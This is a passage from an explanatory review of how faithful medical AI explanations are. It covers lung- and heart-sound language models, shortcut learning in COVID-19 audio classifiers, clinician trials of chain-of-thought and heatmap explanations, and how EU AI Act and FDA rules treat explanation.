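Here *a*ⱼ is the weight on token *j* and *v*ⱼ is the value it passes on. The values are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose an audio token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 2 for every patient. It always adds 1.2 to the output, so it can't help distinguish a healthy lung from a diseased one. A token with a weight of only 0.1 matters more if its value is 2 for one patient and 12 for another, because its contribution then changes from 0.2 to 1.2.

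The weight on the audio tokens may also reflect their position, since they come first in the sequence and language models often give the first few tokens a lot of weight whatever they contain. Even if the weights did reflect use of the recording, the map couldn't show which moment mattered, because four tokens stand for up to ten seconds of sound.

#### No recording, or the wrong one

Wang and colleagues also ran two tests that do measure how much the replies depend on the recording. In one test they removed the recording, and in the other they replaced it with a randomly chosen one from the test set. Text similarity measures how closely the wording of a reply matches the meaning of the reference response.

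| Recording supplied | Accuracy | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 47.8% | 71.8% |
| A random other one | 31.9% | 63.6% |
| None | 28.5% | 57.8% |

The StethoLM paper concludes that its model relies on the recording and doesn't exploit patterns in the text. The model does use the recording, since its accuracy fell by 16 to 19 points without the right one. But the claim about text is doubtful, because StethoLM kept two-thirds of its accuracy with the wrong recording. Even with no recording, it was more accurate than Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model that scored 21.2% with the right one.

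They also credit sound with raising accuracy by 45 points, from 2.8% to 47.8%. But the lower figure comes from the original MedGemma, which lacked StethoLM's training and, they say, refused to answer without a recording. Compared with StethoLM without a recording, which is a fairer baseline, sound adds 19 points.

The random swap is hard to interpret precisely. Some of the replacement recordings must have had the same diagnosis, so the right answer didn't change. Others probably paired a question about a cough with a recording of a heartbeat, which could confuse the model even if it recognised no disease in either recording. The same-label and opposite-label swaps that Lotfinia and colleagues used on X-rays would separate these effects.

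The missing-recording test also showed that StethoLM's training had led it to answer even when there was no sound to analyse. This is a safety problem because a faulty sensor could lead to a plausible diagnosis, as a failed X-ray upload can.

### Removing the sound that the explanation cites

Neither of these tests examines StethoLM's reasons. Suppose a model replies, "Abnormal, because there are crackles as the patient breathes in." Researchers could change the recording in several ways and compare the new replies with what the explanation implies:

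| Change to the recording | Expected reply if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Replaced with silence | Nothing to assess |
| Replaced with a healthy patient's recording | Normal, with no crackles |
| Crackles removed | Normal, with no crackles |
| Equally short pieces removed elsewhere | Abnormal, with crackles as before |
| Crackles moved to breathing out | Abnormal, with the new timing |

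The third and fourth rows matter most because together they test the cited sound rather than the whole recording. If the patient also wheezes, the answer might correctly stay "abnormal" without the crackles, so researchers would have to remove the wheeze too.

Some of the necessary annotations already exist in two of StethoLM's training datasets. In SPRSound, doctors marked 9,089 individual lung sounds. CirCor has the normal heart sounds marked, which would help researchers move a murmur to a different part of the heartbeat.

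The editing would need care, because a rough cut leaves a click that could sound like a crackle. Wheezes are harder to remove because they last longer and overlap with the sound of breathing. Doctors would have to listen to the edited recordings to confirm that the cited sound was gone, as they had to check Gurram's erased lesions.

### Two models that mostly answer

Some of the team behind StethoLM had built an earlier model. In *CaReAQA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller language model on questions and answers that GPT-4o had written from the labels of five datasets. The answers average fewer than eight words, so they may name a murmur but rarely give a reason for a diagnosis.

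The paper's abstract reports 86.2% accuracy, but according to its results table, this is a text-similarity score, which can be high even when a reply names the wrong condition. Accuracy was 70.6%. On one lung dataset, CaReAQA scored 74.7% for similarity but only 23.9% for accuracy, barely above the 20.5% from always giving the most common answer.

CaReAQA reports a score of 7.8% for a language model that received no sound, but that model hadn't been trained on these questions, so the comparison has the same flaw as StethoLM's 2.8%. The main experiments don't test the trained model without its recordings. During training, the CaReAQA model received a random five-second piece of each recording. The recordings average 19 seconds, so the model sometimes had to learn answers about sounds that weren't in the piece it received.

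The model by Wu, Wang and colleagues addresses that last problem. It takes up to 30 seconds of sound from each place on the chest and combines all of a patient's recordings before answering. On CaReAQA's benchmark, 42.6% of its open-ended replies contained the expected answer, compared with 34.9% for CaReAQA. On yes-or-no questions, the two scored almost the same, at 93.5% and 93.1%.

Those last figures are less impressive than they look. A general-purpose model scored 85.0% on the same yes-or-no questions, but only 0.545 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no". This suggests that one answer is right for most of the questions, and that a model could score about 85% by always giving it.

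Wu, Wang and colleagues describe their gains on open-ended questions as better "answer grounding", but the scores measure overlap with the reference text. The answers probably do depend on the recordings to some extent. The best evidence is that when they used at most 10 seconds of each recording instead of 30, yes-or-no accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.1%, and results fell much further on the two datasets with only one recording per patient. In the main experiments, they didn't replace the recordings with silence or with another patient's, and a doctor can't tell from the replies which sound led to the answer.

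### Three explanations of one wheeze

The classifier by Saky and colleagues labels recordings as asthma, bronchial disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), pneumonia or healthy. It correctly labelled 91.2% of 182 test recordings. One branch of the network processes the spectrogram, and the other receives 70 numbers that summarise the sound, such as how sharp or noisy it is.

It comes with three kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap of the spectrogram. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each point in the input as the input gradually changes from silence to the recording. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by averaging its effect in different combinations with the others.

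The only full example is a recording that the model correctly classed as asthma. All three methods highlighted low to middle frequencies, where wheezes occur, and Saky and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the model makes decisions in a physiologically meaningful way. But it is evidence that the explanations are plausible rather than faithful, because the three methods analyse the same network and could all highlight the same shortcut. For diseased lungs in general, Grad-CAM also emphasised a wide band, 400 to 2,000 hertz, which takes up more than a third of the spectrogram's height and contains ordinary breathing as well as wheezes.

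The researchers didn't test any of the explanations for faithfulness. A simple test would have been to filter out the highlighted frequencies, separately filter out an equally large part of the spectrogram elsewhere, and compare the effects on the diagnosis.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that the summary numbers matter much. SHAP ranked these numbers within their own branch, and the top ones included five that describe the overall shape of the sound's frequencies. When the team trained a version without that branch, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.7%, a difference of one recording. The new version may have learned to compensate for the missing branch. Still, a doctor who read the SHAP ranking could easily think the numbers mattered more than they did. Few doctors could check them by ear, and the numbers may partly reflect the microphone.

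### When a cough predicts the label too well

Shortcuts are a serious problem in AI that reads sound, and the clearest case is COVID-19. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. The best classifier used a spoken sentence rather than a cough and had an AUROC of 0.85 (0.5 is guessing), similar to the results of many earlier studies.

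Most of the volunteers had taken a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection were much more strongly correlated among them (0.66) than in the general population (0.15). When the researchers matched infected and uninfected people by age group, gender and reported symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.62.

To see why matching has this effect, suppose 90 of 100 infected volunteers have a cough but only 20 of 100 uninfected ones do. A model that detects only coughing would correctly identify 90% of the infected people and 80% of the others. If researchers instead choose infected and uninfected groups in which half the people cough, the same model would be right half the time in each group, no better than guessing.

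Some of the remaining accuracy may come from differences the researchers hadn't measured, such as background noise. They also simulated screening in the general population. In their middle scenario, where 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model based on symptoms and basic personal details had an AUROC of 0.76, and the audio model had an AUROC of 0.73. Combining them raised it to 0.79, but neither the combined model nor the symptom model was consistently more useful in practice.

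Explanations wouldn't have exposed this problem. If a model classifies a recording as positive and its heatmap highlights the cough, the explanation may be entirely faithful, in that removing the cough would change the answer. But the patient already knows about the cough, and the way people joined the study inflated its link with infection. Only a comparison between people with similar symptoms would show how little else the model had detected.

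StethoLM's training data include recordings that appear to come from the same UK collection. In one published example, the reference response was that the patient probably has COVID-19 because of how their exhalation sounds, with no specific feature of the sound given. StethoLM learned to give almost the same reason. Because little accuracy remained after matching, that reason needs much stronger evidence than a correct label.

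Other teams still report high scores for COVID-19. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Semantic Teachers*, trained audio encoders to represent recordings similarly to written reports. This raised the AUROC for COVID-19 from 0.55 to 0.89 on one set of coughs, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 on coughs from the UK data. These comparisons apparently didn't match people by symptoms, so the larger gain could partly reflect how that dataset was collected. Recordings also reveal a good deal about a patient besides the disease, since the same encoder could tell men's coughs from women's (0.80 and 0.85 on two datasets) and smokers' from non-smokers' (0.83).

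#### Parkinson's disease and dementia

The same difficulty would arise in detecting Parkinson's disease or dementia from speech. Both become more common with age, and age also affects the voice. Suppose a model outputs "probable dementia, because of long pauses". To test whether the pauses affected the answer, researchers would need to shorten them without changing the words, then shorten other parts of the recording by the same amount as a control. To help establish whether the pauses were evidence of dementia or mainly a sign of who had been recorded, they would also have to compare patients with healthy people of similar age and education, recorded with the same equipment.

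## What doctors do with AI explanations

Developers add explanations to medical AI mainly to help doctors decide whether to trust an answer. In some studies, doctors grade the explanations. In others, they use them to make a diagnosis. Grading studies are easier to arrange, but only the second kind can show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

### Grading the explanations

The early grading studies used GPT-4V, one of the first general-purpose models to accept images. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared its explanations for 150 medical exam questions with those by experts. A doctor, a nurse and a medical student chose which they preferred, without knowing who had written them or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. For the 95 questions that GPT-4V got right, they had no preference 61 times, chose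 the expert's explanation 19 times and chose GPT-4V's 15 times. For the 55 it got wrong, they chose the expert's explanation 47 times and never chose GPT-4V's.

Nobody told the judges which answers were wrong, but seeing two explanations that support different options gives a strong clue. The judges may therefore have chosen partly on the answers rather than the reasoning. When they looked for specific errors in the 55 wrong responses, they found a misread image in 42.

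Yang and colleagues also ran one causal test. In one question, GPT-4V diagnosed damage from a blocked lung artery and cited a wedge-shaped shadow on the X-ray. When the researchers removed the X-ray, the model changed its diagnosis to bacterial pneumonia. They conclude that the explanation was not fictional. The test shows that this answer depended on the X-ray, but the researchers would have had to remove only the shadow to show that the answer depended on it.

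Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, graded explanations in more detail. They gave GPT-4V 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had it describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties, who had the official answers, graded each part separately. GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working without reference material. But 35.5% of its right answers came with at least one flawed part, most often the description of the image (27.2%).

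A right answer with a wrong rationale is a warning sign. If the model relied on the rationale, its answer was right by luck, and the same mistake could produce a wrong answer for another patient. If it relied on something else, the rationale is unfaithful, and the doctor doesn't know what the answer was based on.

Some of the flaws were minor, though. In one case, GPT-4V recognised malignant syphilis but failed to attribute two skin lesions, shown from different angles, to the same cause. The physicians also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Another physician graded 34 of the cases too, and agreement about the image descriptions was only 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Physicians who answered more of the questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so the less accurate ones may have missed some.

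Newer models get higher ratings. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists rated responses to 92 questions from Japan's radiology board exam on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. Their respective median ratings were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 and 4.5 for OpenAI's o3, 3 and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 and 2 for GPT-4 Turbo. The radiologists agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.855.

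The study also measured accuracy on 233 questions with and without the images. With the images, Gemini's accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, but o3's rose only from 67% to 72%, an increase that could be due to chance. The radiologists rated o3's image interpretations highly, even though it could answer two-thirds of the questions without any image. o3 may still have used the images it received, but the ratings can't show whether it did, because they measure only how plausible the interpretations were.

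### A trial with 101 radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help doctors reach the right diagnosis. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

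The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the trial ran in late 2025:

| Advice | Radiologists | Accuracy of the AI alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first in the list), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 points |
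| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

The "diagnosis only" advice sometimes included a brief reason, but it averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the chain of thought. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 19.2 points. The chain-of-thought group beat the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points, but this difference was no longer significant at the 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds.

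#### When the AI was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues then counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's. For the ranked lists, they compared only the first diagnosis:

| Advice | AI right, explanation right | AI right, explanation wrong | AI wrong, explanation right | AI wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
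| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

The ranked lists did worst. Radiologists who received them usually went along with the AI's first choice even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. However, the AI was wrong about different cases in each format, which could explain part of the difference in results.

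The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the AI's mistakes. Its table supports this compared with ranked lists, but not compared with a diagnosis alone. Radiologists repeated about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought and 25% to 31% without one. The chain-of-thought figure comes from only four cases, since the AI was right about the other 16.

The second column of the table also casts doubt on this mechanism. When the diagnosis was right but the chain of thought was wrong, the radiologists still agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time. They may have noticed the faulty reasoning and reached the same diagnosis on their own. But if they had relied heavily on the reasoning to decide whether to trust the AI, one would expect agreement to fall when it was wrong.

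#### Better explanations or better answers

Part of the 7.2-point gain over the diagnosis-only group probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with a chain of thought and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 91% of correct diagnoses, so one more could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points (0.91/20), more than half of the gain.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by keeping only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a ranked list and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. Judging by the percentages, only eight cases were left, and the radiologists without AI already got 77.6% of those right, so there was little room to show a difference. In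 an analysis of all 20 cases that adjusted for whether the AI was right, accuracy was still higher with the chain of thought.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so doctors could improve just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they checked its reasons. The trial is good evidence that radiologists did better with step-by-step explanations than with no AI, but weaker evidence that this was because they could see where the AI had gone wrong.

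#### Useful without being faithful

The trial didn't measure whether the chains of thought were faithful. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that other research has found explanations to be unfaithful and therefore of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. The paper also leaves unclear whether the reasoning could have influenced the diagnosis, because it describes the explanation in one place as a rationale leading to the diagnosis and in another as an explanation designed to match a given diagnosis.

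An unfaithful explanation can still help a doctor check an answer. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which diagnoses effusions by detecting chest drains, receives an X-ray of a patient whose drain has already removed the fluid. It answers, "yes, pleural effusion, because the costophrenic angle is blunted". The radiologist sees that the angle is sharp and rejects the answer. The radiologist could check the stated reason against the film even though the model had based its answer on the drain.

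A faithful explanation would have included the drain, which would also have given the radiologist a reason to distrust the model's answers for other patients with drains. Without it, the radiologist might accept a wrong answer on a film that shows both a drain and an angle blunted by old scar tissue.

In *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release about the trial, researcher Stefan Feuerriegel says that a good AI answer is verifiable as well as correct. This is a reasonable goal, but a doctor can verify an answer without learning anything about how the model produced it.

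### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that has learned a shortcut. In their study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed cases of sudden respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

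The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Some of the AI advice then came from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received heatmaps. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. Their effect plausibly ranged from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have had a modest benefit that the study couldn't detect. But clinicians who had the heatmaps still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI.

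*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density that is common at that age. If the heatmaps accurately showed what the model had used, they were closer to faithful than many of the written rationales in other studies. But clinicians would have had to recognise that the highlighted bone had nothing to do with pneumonia and then infer that the model was responding to age. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would have made the fault much clearer.

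*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a smaller study that also found little extra benefit from heatmaps. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap, which was not a significant further gain.

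### Text, heatmaps or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of them not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of advice: a suggested finding alone, or the finding with a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The same classifier made all the suggestions, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

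The text explanations came from the kind of model Kayser's team built in 2022, which first selects a finding and then generates text to justify it. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this measure from plausibility and faithfulness.

Across all the cases, the four kinds of advice led to about the same accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text explanations alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively accurate explanation. When that explanation was text, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had received no explanation.

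A more accurate explanation isn't always better. If the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and its explanation describes a shadow that isn't there, the false description may alert the doctor. If the shadow is there but comes from a partly collapsed lung, the doctor can confirm the description and then accept the wrong diagnosis. To catch this error, the doctor also has to check whether the shadow supports pneumonia.

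Text and heatmaps worked best together when right answers came with accurate explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. In those cases, participants who received both were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone.

The participants didn't notice that the text could mislead them. They liked text alone best and heatmaps alone least, so a survey of doctors' preferences would have favoured the format that misled them most. They also judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

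### Why the results differ

The effects of text and heatmaps differed across the three experiments. Text increased agreement with wrong answers in the Kayser study, but radiologists in the Spitzer trial accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without a chain of thought. Heatmaps had little effect in the Jabbour study but made written explanations safer in the Kayser study.

The tasks probably explain some of the difference. Spitzer and colleagues had specialists name a disease with no options to choose from. In a difficult case, the AI can suggest a disease that the radiologist hadn't considered, and recognising that it fits is easier than thinking of it. The other two studies asked participants, most of whom weren't radiologists, about findings or diseases that the researchers had already named. The AI could suggest fewer new possibilities to these participants, and they were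 less able to judge its reasons.

The cases also differed. A wrong answer with an accurate explanation misled Kayser's participants most, but that combination never occurred in the chain-of-thought group of Spitzer's trial, so the trial can't show whether experienced radiologists would be misled by it.

The most promising explanation seems to be whether the reader can check the stated reason, though none of the studies tested this separately. A heatmap alone shows where to look but not what to look for, and a short sentence may name a sign without showing where it is. Together they make a specific claim about part of the film, which may be why the combination worked well. This could also explain why a chain of thought that names several findings helps, but the 94.0% agreement after faulty reasoning suggests that radiologists don't always check, or don't need to.

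None of the three studies varied how faithful the explanations were. To measure the effect of faithfulness, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same AI answers. One group would get explanations that had passed tests with edited images, and the other would get equally accurate clinical descriptions that hadn't influenced the model. If both groups did equally well on individual cases, the benefit of the explanations would come from giving doctors something to check. The researchers could then ask the doctors to predict which new patients the model would get wrong, a task where knowing the model's real reasons should matter more.

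### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation, such as a hospital, makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

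This right belongs to the patient rather than the doctor, and applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes emergency triage, but software that reads scans usually counts as a medical device, which the Act treats as high-risk under Annex I instead. Article 86 therefore seems not to cover most of the systems that explain X-rays or heart sounds.

The EU has also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, under which these duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists the same dates as the latest possible ones under the original proposal. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not formally postpone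 it. But the delayed chapter also defines which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how far anyone can use the right before the new dates.

Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness. A hospital could accurately explain the AI's role by saying that the software marked a patient as low priority and a nurse confirmed it, without knowing why the software assigned that priority. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" may require more. If a triage system gave a patient low priority because of age, an explanation that cited only the patient's mild symptoms would arguably leave out a main element. But the wording doesn't require the hospital to test whether the stated reasons caused the output.

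In the United States, the nearest equivalent is a condition software must meet to avoid regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces it to a 2016 law that excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the last is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

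Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software meeting the criteria is exempt from device regulation, while other software is subject to it. Explanation is therefore a condition of the exemption rather than a general duty. The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from recording devices, so an AI that reads chest X-rays can't gain the exemption by providing good explanations. The condition matters more for software that makes recommendations from clinical notes.

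The guidance asks for general information about how the software works. Frier Levitt, a law firm, reports that the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patients the software is for, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Most of this would be the same for every patient, so it couldn't show what caused a particular recommendation. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. That is sensible, because checking takes time. Even in the Kayser study, where nobody's life was at stake, participants spent about seven seconds longer on each X-ray that had a written explanation.

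The "basis" for a recommendation could mean either the medical evidence that supports it or whatever caused the software to make it. The two are usually the same for a program that follows a published guideline, but they may differ for a language model, and the condition as worded doesn't require a test of whether they do. For example, a model could reach its recommendation from the patient's age and still cite sound clinical evidence for a doctor to review.
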